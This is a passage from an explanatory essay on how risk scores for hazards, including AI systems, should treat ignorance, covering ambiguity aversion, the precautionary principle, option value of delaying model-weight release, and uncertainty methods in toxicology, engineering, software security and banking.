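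*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) compared two sources of ambiguity. Eighty people working for US insurers priced cover for homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a possible claim of $100,000 per home. Two modelling firms either agreed on an annual probability of 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one giving 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% higher for the disagreement.

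Plain averaging may explain most of that apparent ambiguity aversion. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who gave the two figures equal weight would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000 and would charge 25% more without any dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of the two figures. They also checked their results against the ordinary average, but used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. Measured against $1,250, the average mark-up is 28% for the range and 33% for the disagreement, compared with 28% when the firms agreed on 1%. Aversion may explain more of the difference in median premiums. The median insurer added nothing to the expected loss when the firms agreed on the probability, but added 20% for the range and 54% for the disagreement.

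Insurers also have reasons to charge for ambiguity that other assessors may not share. If several companies estimate the same unknown risk, the one with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price and wins the customer, so the winning estimate is likely to be too low. Hogarth and Kunreuther note that a surcharge protects against this. A company must also avoid bankruptcy, and *Ambiguity and insurance* derives higher premiums for ambiguous risks by assuming that an insurer maximises profit while keeping its estimated chance of ruin within limits. According to Dietz and Niehoerster (2019), actuaries and underwriters appear to rely on simple rules of thumb in practice. The experiments therefore show that experts charge for ignorance, but this does not mean that an assessor with no customers to lose and no risk of bankruptcy should do the same.

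An underwriter may add an allowance for ambiguity to the premium an actuary recommends without realising that the premium already includes one, which counts the same ignorance twice. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters each disclose their adjustments. The equivalent for a risk rating would be to show how much of the score was added for ignorance.

### When free information looks harmful

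Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would find absurd. Their examples include refusing information and being influenced by sunk costs, which no decision can recover.

This can happen with the urn. Suppose a player who follows maxmin has chosen "black or yellow". Before revealing the ball, a referee offers to tell the player for free whether it is yellow, and then to let the player switch to "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win and switching makes no difference. If it is not yellow, the player is choosing between red and black. Red makes up between a third and all of the non-yellow balls, while black makes up between none and two-thirds. Red has the better worst case, so the player switches.

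The player therefore switches in the only situation where switching matters. Seen from the start, accepting the referee's offer means ending up with "red or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of 1/3, while refusing means keeping "black or yellow", which has a chance of 2/3. A player who foresees this will refuse the free information and might even pay to avoid it. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to do either, because they can always ignore free information.

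The player could resolve in advance never to switch. But after hearing that the ball is not yellow, the player would be holding a bet on black instead of red only because of a prize for yellow that nobody can win any more, which is close to honouring a sunk cost.

This is a serious objection to using such a rule for AI systems, because one argument for a combined score is that it rewards developers for testing more, and a rule that sometimes makes a free test look harmful undermines that argument. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that there is no useful way to update the "beliefs" in these models. The weighted scores for B and C largely avoid this second objection, since the assessor updates the failure rates from the test results in the ordinary way and applies the weight only afterwards. They don't avoid the first objection, because it concerns the choices that the rule leads to.

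Sujoy Mukerji, one of the economists behind the smooth model, replied in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* that many of the key criticisms do not apply to several of the newer models. He also considered Ellsberg's urns too narrow a test, because other settings better show why reasonable people might want to take ambiguity into account. Theorists have found conditions under which even maxmin avoids reversals like the one in the urn, but these require the order in which information arrives to be fixed in advance. A company could come close to that by committing to a programme of tests before it rates a system, but it could not fix the order of surprises after release.

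Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the usual choices to a habit from everyday life, where it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds because the person offering them may have arranged the odds. People apply the habit even in experiments where nobody has rigged the urn. If this is right, the wariness is a mistake in the laboratory but may be reasonable in a risk assessment, because a developer who chooses which test results to publish can influence how the odds appear. An assessor then has good reason to suspect that the unpublished results are worse. The reinsurers who refused cover were reasoning this way. But such suspicion raises the expected harm, so it does not require a separate aversion to ambiguity.

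### Whether beliefs should be precise

A related dispute in philosophy concerns belief more than choice. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, we should not assign precise probabilities at all (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*). In his view, a range of probabilities correctly describes what unspecific evidence supports, even for someone with unlimited time to think.

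B shows why this is appealing. Its mean depends heavily on the prior, and 300 clean trials give no reason to prefer the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior. Someone who agreed with Joyce could keep both priors and report a mean of 0.17% to 0.33%. This supports showing the range, as a two-part report does. It does not by itself support a higher score, because someone who knows the range still has to decide how cautious to be.

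Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because no acceptable rule connects imprecise ones to action. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The player knows that both bets will be offered, one after the other, and that their opinion about rain won't change in between. Rejecting both makes no sense, because accepting both guarantees a $5 profit.

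Anyone with a precise probability of rain will accept at least one of the two bets, because the first is favourable if that probability is below 60% and the second is favourable if it is above 40%. But suppose the player's probability is a range from 10% to 80%, and the player judges each bet alone by its worst case. The first bet loses $5 on average at 80%, and the second loses $7.50 on average at 10%, so the player rejects both and gives up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

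A rule could avoid this by using the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to justify betting as if the probability were exactly 45%. The same objection applies to the weighted rule, which converts B's range into a score of exactly 0.70%. The objection is damaging if the rule is meant to respect vague evidence, but it matters less if the rule is meant to be cautious, because a cautious person can accept that the exact figure is partly a matter of choice.

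Elga also rejects rules that link one choice to another. If turning down the first bet obliges the player to accept the second, then that player is rationally required to accept a bet that someone else with the same beliefs may decline, even though both care only about money.

Several philosophers have disputed the argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximising the minimum expected utility against Elga's objection.

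That rule does better in Elga's example if the player looks ahead. Once the player holds the first bet, adding the second replaces a possible loss with a certain gain of $5, so the player will accept it. A player who rejects the first bet will reject the second too and gain nothing. A player who foresees this compares $5 with zero and accepts the first bet. The player therefore misses the $5 by judging each bet as if the other did not exist. Elga notes that his argument does not count against maxmin as advice for people who are less than perfectly rational, as all risk assessors are.

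Neither dispute shows that rationality requires ambiguity aversion. A person who treats B and C as equal for a single use makes no mistake. An ambiguity-averse person can also give a coherent account of preferring C, but has to plan ahead and may sometimes have a reason to avoid free information. The preference is best understood as a choice for whoever bears the consequences to make, not a fact about B that an assessor can discover.

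A problem like the one in Elga's example also arises in risk ratings. Suppose a company uses two systems and knows that exactly one has a serious flaw. The evidence puts the chance that it is the first between 10% and 80%, so the chance that it is the second is between 20% and 90%. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst case and 0.3 on the best, the first system scores 59% and the second 69%. Adding the scores gives 1.28 flawed systems, although the company knows there is exactly one. Expected harms can be added across systems, but scores that include a penalty for ambiguity generally cannot, so a company that uses such scores has to rate the systems together.

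## What does the precautionary principle ask for when evidence is thin?

Governments have to decide how cautious to be on everyone's behalf. Many follow the precautionary principle, which says they should act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s and is now part of European Union law and many international agreements. Its wording varies, and only some versions affect the risk score itself.

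### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment when serious or irreversible damage threatens. They can still reject a measure because it costs too much, and the principle doesn't specify which measure to choose.

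In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement* of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) calls for precautions against an activity that threatens health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established how it causes harm. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

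A company could apply either version to System B, which has had 300 trials without a failure. Under the Rio wording, the company could not put off a cheap safeguard, such as having staff review B's answers, just because nobody has proved B dangerous. Under the Wingspread wording, B's developer would have to show that B is safe enough. If the company wants a 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 0.5%, B's bound of 0.99% is too high. The developer would need about 300 more trials without a failure, and B has roughly an even chance of achieving that.

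The assessor doesn't have to change B's score in either case. The mean stays at 0.33% until new results come in, and the rule determines what the company does in the meantime. A burden of proof also gives developers a reason to test more, and that incentive is one of the main arguments for a combined score. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that when a product instead counts as safe until proven otherwise, its maker may deliberately avoid gathering information about it.

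### Assessing a risk and managing it

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) separates risk assessment, in which scientists evaluate a danger, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it, and places the precautionary principle in risk management. Officials may use the principle when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. How much risk to accept is then a political decision.

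The Commission wants something close to a two-part report from the scientists. Where possible, they should give their assessment along with their views on how reliable it is and what remains uncertain.

The Commission still lets scientists account for some ignorance in the assessment. When they set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, they apply a safety factor, which is larger when the data are less certain. The Commission calls this a prudential approach and treats it as part of the scientific opinion. The precautionary principle applies when the data are too thin for such methods, for example when scientists suspect that a substance causes a disease but have not demonstrated it. Scientists therefore include ignorance in the figure when an agreed method can convert it into a margin, and officials decide how to handle the rest.

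This arrangement makes it possible to count the same ignorance twice, once in the safety factor and again in the official response. To prevent this, the Commission says officials should know which allowances the scientists have already made. It also warns that accumulated worst-case assumptions exaggerate the real risk, although they give some assurance that nobody has underestimated it. For example, if an assessor multiplies three inputs and sets each at twice its likely value, the result is eight times what the likely values would give.

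European law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the producer shows otherwise. The European Commission declined to make this a general rule and preferred to decide case by case. Such a presumption is a policy for acting under ignorance and does not mean that the product has been found harmful.

### Precaution as a rule about belief

Some philosophers apply precaution to the estimate itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which an assessor gives a serious harm a higher probability than the evidence would otherwise justify. The German philosopher Hans Jonas similarly recommended giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Martin Peterson had argued that no version of the principle works for decisions with potentially fatal outcomes. He suggested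 keeping it as a rule about what decision-makers should believe. In his view, it matters more that their beliefs protect human health than that they are true.

The critics John Harris and Søren Holm replied that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts people's picture of the world and may do more harm than good in the long run. This distortion becomes a problem in risk scores when someone has to compare two dangers, because neither score shows what the evidence supports.

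*Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* (Juzaszek, 2025) offers a way to be cautious without this distortion. It draws on the idea that high stakes can change how much evidence a belief requires without being evidence themselves. In the philosopher Keith DeRose's example, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, he is content to come back on Saturday. If a large cheque will bounce unless he pays money in before Monday, he goes in to check the opening hours, even though the bank is just as likely to be open on Saturday as in the first case.

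A regulator could treat B the same way. Given its 300 clean trials, there is about a 22% chance that B's true failure rate is above 0.5%. The regulator might restrict a video-game assistant only if that chance were over 50%, but restrict a system that calculates drug doses if it were over 10%. The same 22% estimate would then lead the regulator to allow B in games but restrict it for drug doses.

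### When to plan for the worst case

The maxmin rule from the debate about Ellsberg's urn compares options by their lowest average value across a range of probabilities. Writers on precaution often use a simpler rule, maximin, which ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option is worth 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, while another is worth 15 in good circumstances and 5 in bad ones. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the good circumstances are 99% likely and the options are worth 6.99 and 14.9 on average.

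In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to situations that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
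- The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

B's ordinary failures don't meet the first condition, because we know a good deal from 300 trials about how often it fails. An ability that nobody has tested for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, might meet it. The fourth condition still requires some assessment of whether the threat is credible. Hopster finds that scholars of the principle seem to agree on this requirement, though they disagree about much else.

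Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, several rules that usually conflict with maximin will recommend it too. The conditions then give little guidance when the precaution requires giving up a lot, as it often does. The second condition is particularly hard to meet for a system that many people would find useful.

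### Sunstein's objection and Steel's answer

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. If governments must prevent every activity that might be harmful, they must also refrain from regulations that might be harmful. Strict approval rules for new drugs, for example, protect patients from dangerous medicines but leave others untreated while they wait.

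Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because of loss aversion. They dislike a loss more than they dislike missing an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new product might do and neglect the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to look at one danger at a time and ignore the side effects of regulating it.

Defenders reply that most versions of the principle cover only severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. They cite *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case studies in which governments responded too slowly to hazards such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had not regulated at all, while in others they had taken only minor measures, such as requiring a warning label on American products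 containing saccharin. This is some evidence that governments err more often by waiting. But forgone benefits are harder to trace than injuries, because nobody can identify the patients an abandoned drug would have saved.

Steel's own answer to Sunstein doesn't depend on that record. He begins with a general requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. A particular version of the principle then specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed and which precaution to take. The precaution must be proportional to the threat, which Steel judges by consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

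Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that calculates drug doses. One version of the principle is "If something might possibly cause serious harm, ban it." The system might give a fatal dose, but so might a tired doctor working without it. This version therefore implies that the hospital should both ban the system and not ban it, so it fails the consistency test.

A second version is "If there is scientific evidence that something causes serious harm, restrict it." If tests have found dangerous doses and no evidence suggests that a three-month delay would harm patients, this version supports the delay and gives no reason against it. If a pharmacist could check every dose and provide the same protection at less cost, that would be the more efficient precaution. If studies had shown that delay also harms patients, the hospital would need a different version or a milder precaution.

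The consistency test works only if the hospital judges both risks by the same standard. If an assessor raises the system's risk score because of ignorance but leaves the risk of delay at its best estimate, the comparison favours delay before anyone applies the precautionary principle.

### Stirling's case against a single figure

So far the argument has concerned what to do once an assessor has an estimate. Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts should often resist giving a single estimate in the first place. He classifies incomplete knowledge by whether people have a sound basis for the probabilities and whether they understand and agree on the possible outcomes:

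| | Outcomes understood and agreed | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| No sound basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling uses "uncertainty" in his grid for what economists call ambiguity. He uses "ambiguity" for cases in which it is unclear what the outcomes are or which of them matter, and "ignorance" only for cases in which knowledge of both probabilities and outcomes is missing.

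System A's failure rate, measured over 30,000 trials, is a matter of risk. The use of a new model to write malware is a matter of uncertainty, because people can foresee it but don't know how likely it is. The résumé-screening results are a case of ambiguity, because the researchers had plenty of data but could not use it to settle what counts as discrimination. Chlorofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerants, are a historical example of ignorance. Companies had sold them for about forty years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, and no earlier safety score could have included a harm that nobody had thought of.

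Reporting a single figure treats all four conditions as risk and hides the assumptions behind the figure. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* points out that different assumptions can produce very different answers, so interested parties have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that give the number they want. Stirling recommends that experts instead give several answers and state the assumptions behind each. For B, this could mean reporting a separate mean for each prior.

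A company still has to accept or reject B, so someone must decide how much weight to give each answer. Even under Stirling's approach, a manager who wants to deploy B can pick the lower figure, but other people can see that the manager made a choice and what the alternatives were.

### The value of waiting when a step cannot be undone

Another argument for caution is that it can keep options open. This argument requires neither a dislike of uncertainty nor a special rule for catastrophes. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping options open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and people may learn more later. People who leave a rainforest standing can still cut it down next year, but they cannot restore it once they have cut it down. Economists call the extra value of the reversible choice its option value,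 or quasi-option value.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a new AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, it brings a further benefit of 40 if the model is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. A year of testing would reveal which is true. The developer could also keep the weights private for that year and sell access to the model, which would bring a benefit of 5 and reveal just as much, and could withdraw the model before any harm occurred. (All of these figures are invented.)

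| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 |
| Publish now | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 22 |
| Wait a year without learning anything, then publish | 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if harmless | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |
| Sell access for a year, then publish only if harmless | 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 37 |

Testing first is better than publishing now, which is better than never publishing. Testing gives up the first year's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. The case for waiting rests on the developer's ability to learn something before deciding whether to publish, not on a higher risk estimate, since the chance of danger is 20% in every row.

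Publishing now would be better than testing first if it brought a first-year benefit of more than 20. With the original benefit of 10, testing first is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10%. If the tests would detect only half of dangerous models, testing first is worth 22, the same as publishing now. A delay in which nobody learns anything is worse than immediate publication. A developer who cannot defend the 20% estimate can still ask whether there is good reason to think the chance of danger is above 10%.

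Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If researchers would have used the model to find a treatment a year earlier, the deaths during that year are permanent, and the developer has to count preventing them in the first year's benefit. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke made a similar point about climate change, where inaction is the irreversible step because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Waiting also prevents less harm if a competitor is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

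Selling access first does best in the example because it provides some benefit, some protection and new information. The economist Alan Randall argues that a good precaution should protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The Commission also recommends considering less restrictive measures that protect people equally well. Selling access is less attractive if customers can do serious harm before the developer notices, or if most of the benefit comes from letting outsiders inspect and modify the weights.

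Irreversibility can legitimately raise the risk score by making the harm more severe. The Commission says scientists should assess, among other things, the persistence and reversibility of damage, and a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw may do more harm than one its developer can switch off. In the example, the loss of 100 already includes that extra harm, and the comparison between publishing now and testing first includes the value of waiting. Raising the score again because the weights cannot be recalled would count the irreversibility twice.

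## What happens when ignorance is built into the number?

Toxicologists have used safety factors to convert missing knowledge into numbers since the 1950s. The European Commission treats these factors as part of the scientific assessment. Engineers, software-security teams and banks have their own methods. The methods differ in how much a reader can still learn about what the assessor did and didn't know.

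### Tenfold factors for chemicals

Toxicologists often know what dose harms a rat and have to work out what dose is safe for people. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) sets out the method of the US Environmental Protection Agency for harms other than cancer. Assessors take the highest dose at which a study found no significant harm and divide it by an uncertainty factor. The result is the reference dose, a daily intake that is unlikely to cause appreciable harm over a lifetime. The uncertainty factor is a product of smaller factors, each for a particular gap:

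| Gap | Divide by |
|---|---|
| People differ in sensitivity | 10 |
| The data come from animals | 10 |
| The study was much shorter than a lifetime | 10 |
| Even the lowest dose tested caused harm | 10 |
| Other weaknesses, such as few species tested | up to 10, by judgement |

Suppose rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but the study lasted only 90 days and nobody has good data on people. The first three gaps apply:

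50 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day

For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 3.5 milligrams a day. If a lifetime study found the same safe dose in rats, one of the factors of ten would no longer apply and the limit would rise to 35 milligrams. Someone who takes in 7 milligrams a day would go from twice the limit to a fifth of it, although the chemical is the same.

Only part of the factor of 1,000 represents ignorance, because people differ in sensitivity and more research would not change that. The EPA concedes that the original choice of factors of ten seems to have been rather arbitrary, though later analysis gave it some support. In 2002 an EPA review recommended a maximum total factor of 3,000, because a figure calculated with a larger one would give very little information about the chemical.

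The EPA also reports ignorance beside the number. In its toxicity database, it grades its confidence in the main study, the body of data and the reference dose itself as high, medium or low. The EPA's *IRIS Toxicity Values* says that such values carry "uncertainty spanning perhaps an order of magnitude". A missing study can therefore lower both the dose and the confidence grade, and an official who responds to a low grade by tightening the limit further may count the same gap twice. In practice, officials seem more likely to disregard the stated uncertainty, since Dourson and colleagues (2016) found that risk managers have generally not based decisions on it.

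### Three ratings multiplied together

The uncertainty factor at least comes with a list of reasons. For decades, engineers used a less transparent method in failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure for finding the ways a product could fail. They rated each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and for detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it). They then multiplied the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. Ignorance raises the last two ratings, because engineers typically give a 10 for occurrence to a technology nobody has used before and a 10 for detection to a fault nobody has a test for.

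These two invented hazards in a car get the same number:

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hose bursts | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Dashboard trim rattles | 2 | 4 | 10 | 80 |

The rattle scores as high as the burst hose only because nobody has a test for rattles. Multiplying the ratings also has no clear meaning, because they are ranks, so a severity of 10 is not five times as bad as a severity of 2.

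The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, which American and German car-industry associations published in 2019, dropped the product because it gave the three ratings equal weight, so very different combinations could produce the same number. The handbook replaced it with a table that gives each combination a high, medium or low priority for action, based first on severity, then occurrence, then detection. The hose gets a high priority and the rattle gets a low one.

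Ignorance still affects priority in the new table, but the size of the effect depends on how serious the failure would be. If the hose's occurrence rating were 2, its priority would be low with good checks and high with very poor ones. The rattle stays at low priority even though nobody can test for it.

### An unconfirmed software flaw

In both of these methods, knowing less makes the rating worse. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, is an example of the reverse. Its base score assumes the reasonable worst-case impact, and further metrics then adjust it, according to the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the system.

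One of those metrics in version 3.1 is report confidence, which CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* defines as the degree of confidence that the flaw exists and that the known technical details are credible. If researchers or the software's maker have confirmed the flaw, the analyst multiplies the score by 1. If the reports are vague or contradictory, the value is "unknown" and the multiplier is 0.92. That lowers a base score of 7.5 (high severity) to 6.9 (medium).

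Lowering the score for doubt makes some sense, because a flaw that may not exist has a lower expected harm than one that certainly does. But if the report had an even chance of being false, the expected harm would fall by half, not by 8%. A vaguely reported flaw can also be worse than anyone has described. Leaving the field blank has the same effect as entering "confirmed", so an analyst who records a doubt produces a lower score than one who records nothing.

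FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retired report confidence. The security company behind Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* attributes this to the fact that analysts almost always gave it the same value. Version 4.0 kept a metric called exploit maturity, which records whether attackers have a working way to use the flaw. If nobody fills it in, the score assumes that attacks are already happening. (A blank had the same worst-case effect in version 3.1.)

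The worst-case default gives organisations a reason to look for evidence, because the score falls if they find no reported attacks and no published method of attack. FIRST's *Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding this information. But an organisation that never adds it gives all its flaws the worst value for exploit maturity, so the metric doesn't help it choose which to fix first. The value "Unreported" also has a weakness, since it can include flaws that have been attacked without anyone noticing.

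FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the string of values behind it. A careful reader can at least use that string to tell whether the worst case comes from known attacks or from an empty field.

### A best estimate with a margin on top

Banks in the European Union go further and separate the allowance for ignorance from the estimate. Large banks use their own models to estimate how many borrowers will default, and these estimates help determine how much capital the banks must hold. Under EU law, a bank with less data has to be more conservative, and the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines set out how.

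The bank first corrects any error whose direction it knows, which gives a best estimate. It then adds a margin of conservatism for what remains uncertain, in three categories: weaknesses in data and methods, changes in circumstances such as looser lending standards, and ordinary statistical error. The bank must quantify and document the margin separately, and it may not use the margin in place of fixing the underlying problem.

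Suppose 200 of a bank's 10,000 loans defaulted last year, a rate of 2%. The bank discovers that its records miss some defaults and corrects the rate to 2.2%. It then adds 0.1 percentage points because the correction is uncertain, 0.1 because it has recently changed its lending standards, and 0.2 for statistical error. (The figures are invented.) The capital calculation uses 2.6%, but a supervisor can see that the bank expects 2.2% and why it added the rest. If the bank later repairs its records, it will be clear that the first 0.1 should shrink.

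This is the "visible margin" from the comparison of Systems B and C. Of the four methods, only this one shows both the best estimate and the cautious figure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin from developers.

### Effort drawn to the least-studied hazards

Hiding the best estimate matters most when people use the scores to compare hazards. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) made this their main objection to cautious scoring in *The Perils of Prudence*. They were writing about cancer risk, for which the EPA calculated a "plausible upper bound" by choosing pessimistic assumptions at nearly every step. It often assumed, for example, that factories ran at full capacity and that some people spent their whole lives outdoors at the most polluted spot.

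Assessors exaggerate risks most where they know least, which can change the ranking in a way that exaggerating every risk by the same proportion would not. Good statistics on road deaths keep them from overstating the danger of cars by much, whereas estimates for a suspected carcinogen routinely varied by a factor of 100 or more.

Suppose pesticide X has a true risk of 2 and pesticide Y has a true risk of 1. Assessors know less about Y, so to be cautious they overestimate its risk by a factor of ten and X's by a factor of two. Y then scores 10 and X scores 4. A regulator who relies on these scores will restrict Y, which will increase harm because farmers will switch to X.

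Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a real comparison between two risks that were estimated differently. When the EPA decided in 1985 to cut lead in petrol, critics objected that refiners would replace it with benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed more than 1,000 times the usual outdoor concentration, and it included other pessimistic assumptions. The lead estimate covered only effects that studies had found at or near current exposures, and for adults it counted only white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, the EPA estimated that less lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at petrol stations. The gap was too wide for the difference in method to reverse the ranking, but with a narrower gap it might have done so.

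Nichols and Zeckhauser's remedy is to act on the mean estimate of risk. If scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the mean is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious figure of 1 in 10,000, but nearly twice the most likely figure. People who want more protection against cancer can give each case more weight in the decision without exaggerating how many cases there will be. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that nobody has an objective basis for the probabilities at some steps of the estimate, and that officials would have to rely on experts' judgement there.

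The objection is more damaging when the score is used to choose repairs than when it is used to choose tests. A company that can repair only one of Systems B and C would choose B if it went by their upper bounds of 0.99% and 0.39%. Yet there is about a 64% chance that B is already the safer of the two, and nobody has seen it fail, so the engineers would not know what to repair. If the company can test only one, B is the right choice because it has been studied less, and further trials would teach the company much more about B than about C.

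### How cautious inputs multiply

The European Commission warns that the exaggeration also multiplies from step to step. Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that setting each of five independent factors at twice its expected value gives a result 32 times the expected risk.

Something similar happens with percentiles. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent inputs, such as how much of a chemical a factory releases, how much of it people take in and how harmful each unit is. Assume that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the calculation short:

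- The 95th percentile of each input lies 1.645σ above its median, so using it for all three puts the product 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its own median.
- Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ.
- The product is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above its median, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

The assessor accepted a one in 20 chance of underestimating each input, which led to about a one in 450 chance of underestimating the risk. With five inputs, the chance would be about one in 8,500. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* shows that the size of the effect depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile the assessor chooses.

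If the 95th percentile of each of three inputs is five times its median, multiplying the 95th percentiles together gives a score 125 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the product is only about 16 times the median, and the mean is about four times the median.

Finkel replied in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989) that this argument confuses how likely a figure is to be too low with how much too low it might be. Many uncertain quantities have a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean far above the median. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, for example, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre. Only about 20% of the homes exceeded that level, so the average looks pessimistic for a typical home.

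The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 review of the EPA's methods, calculates that if the median is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If the median is uncertain by a factor of 25, the mean and the 95th percentile are almost the same. With even wider uncertainty, the 95th percentile falls below the mean, so multiplying several 95th-percentile figures together underestimates the expected risk.

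The objection and Finkel's reply are each right for different amounts of uncertainty. For inputs like these, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median and the 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times the median. The mean and the 95th percentile are equal when σ is 3.29, and both are then more than 200 times the median. In the example, where the 95th percentile is five times the median, three cautious inputs give a score about 30 times the mean, so the objection holds. Finkel's reply holds only when uncertainty is much wider.

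Some chemicals have uncertainty on that scale. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a dry-cleaning fluid whose estimated risk varied by a factor of 35,000 when analysts tried two options at each of three steps. They present this as a case of extreme exaggeration. But if the two options at each step were equally likely and the steps were independent, the highest of the eight estimates would be less than eight times the mean, while the lowest would be thousands of times below it.

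The two sides also agree that assessors should show how likely each possible risk is. Finkel wants this to replace single estimates, so that officials choose their level of caution openly, while Nichols and Zeckhauser want officials to act on the mean. The National Academies appendix defends cautious figures for screening, which aims to ensure that no serious danger escapes further study, and accepts that ranking may require central estimates. It adds that two risks can rank one way on their means and the other way on their upper bounds, as B and C do, and that neither ranking alone is correct.

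### When ignorance costs nothing

Leaving ignorance out of a risk score avoids exaggeration, but it can let companies profit from gaps in knowledge. In *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand*, Finkel and Gray (2021) explain that US decision-makers tend to treat a chemical's risk as zero until an official body publishes a toxicity value, so companies that sell the chemical benefit from delay. By 2009 researchers had evidence that the solvent 1-bromopropane could harm reproduction, damage nerves and cause cancer, but in 2020 the EPA was still finalising its assessment.

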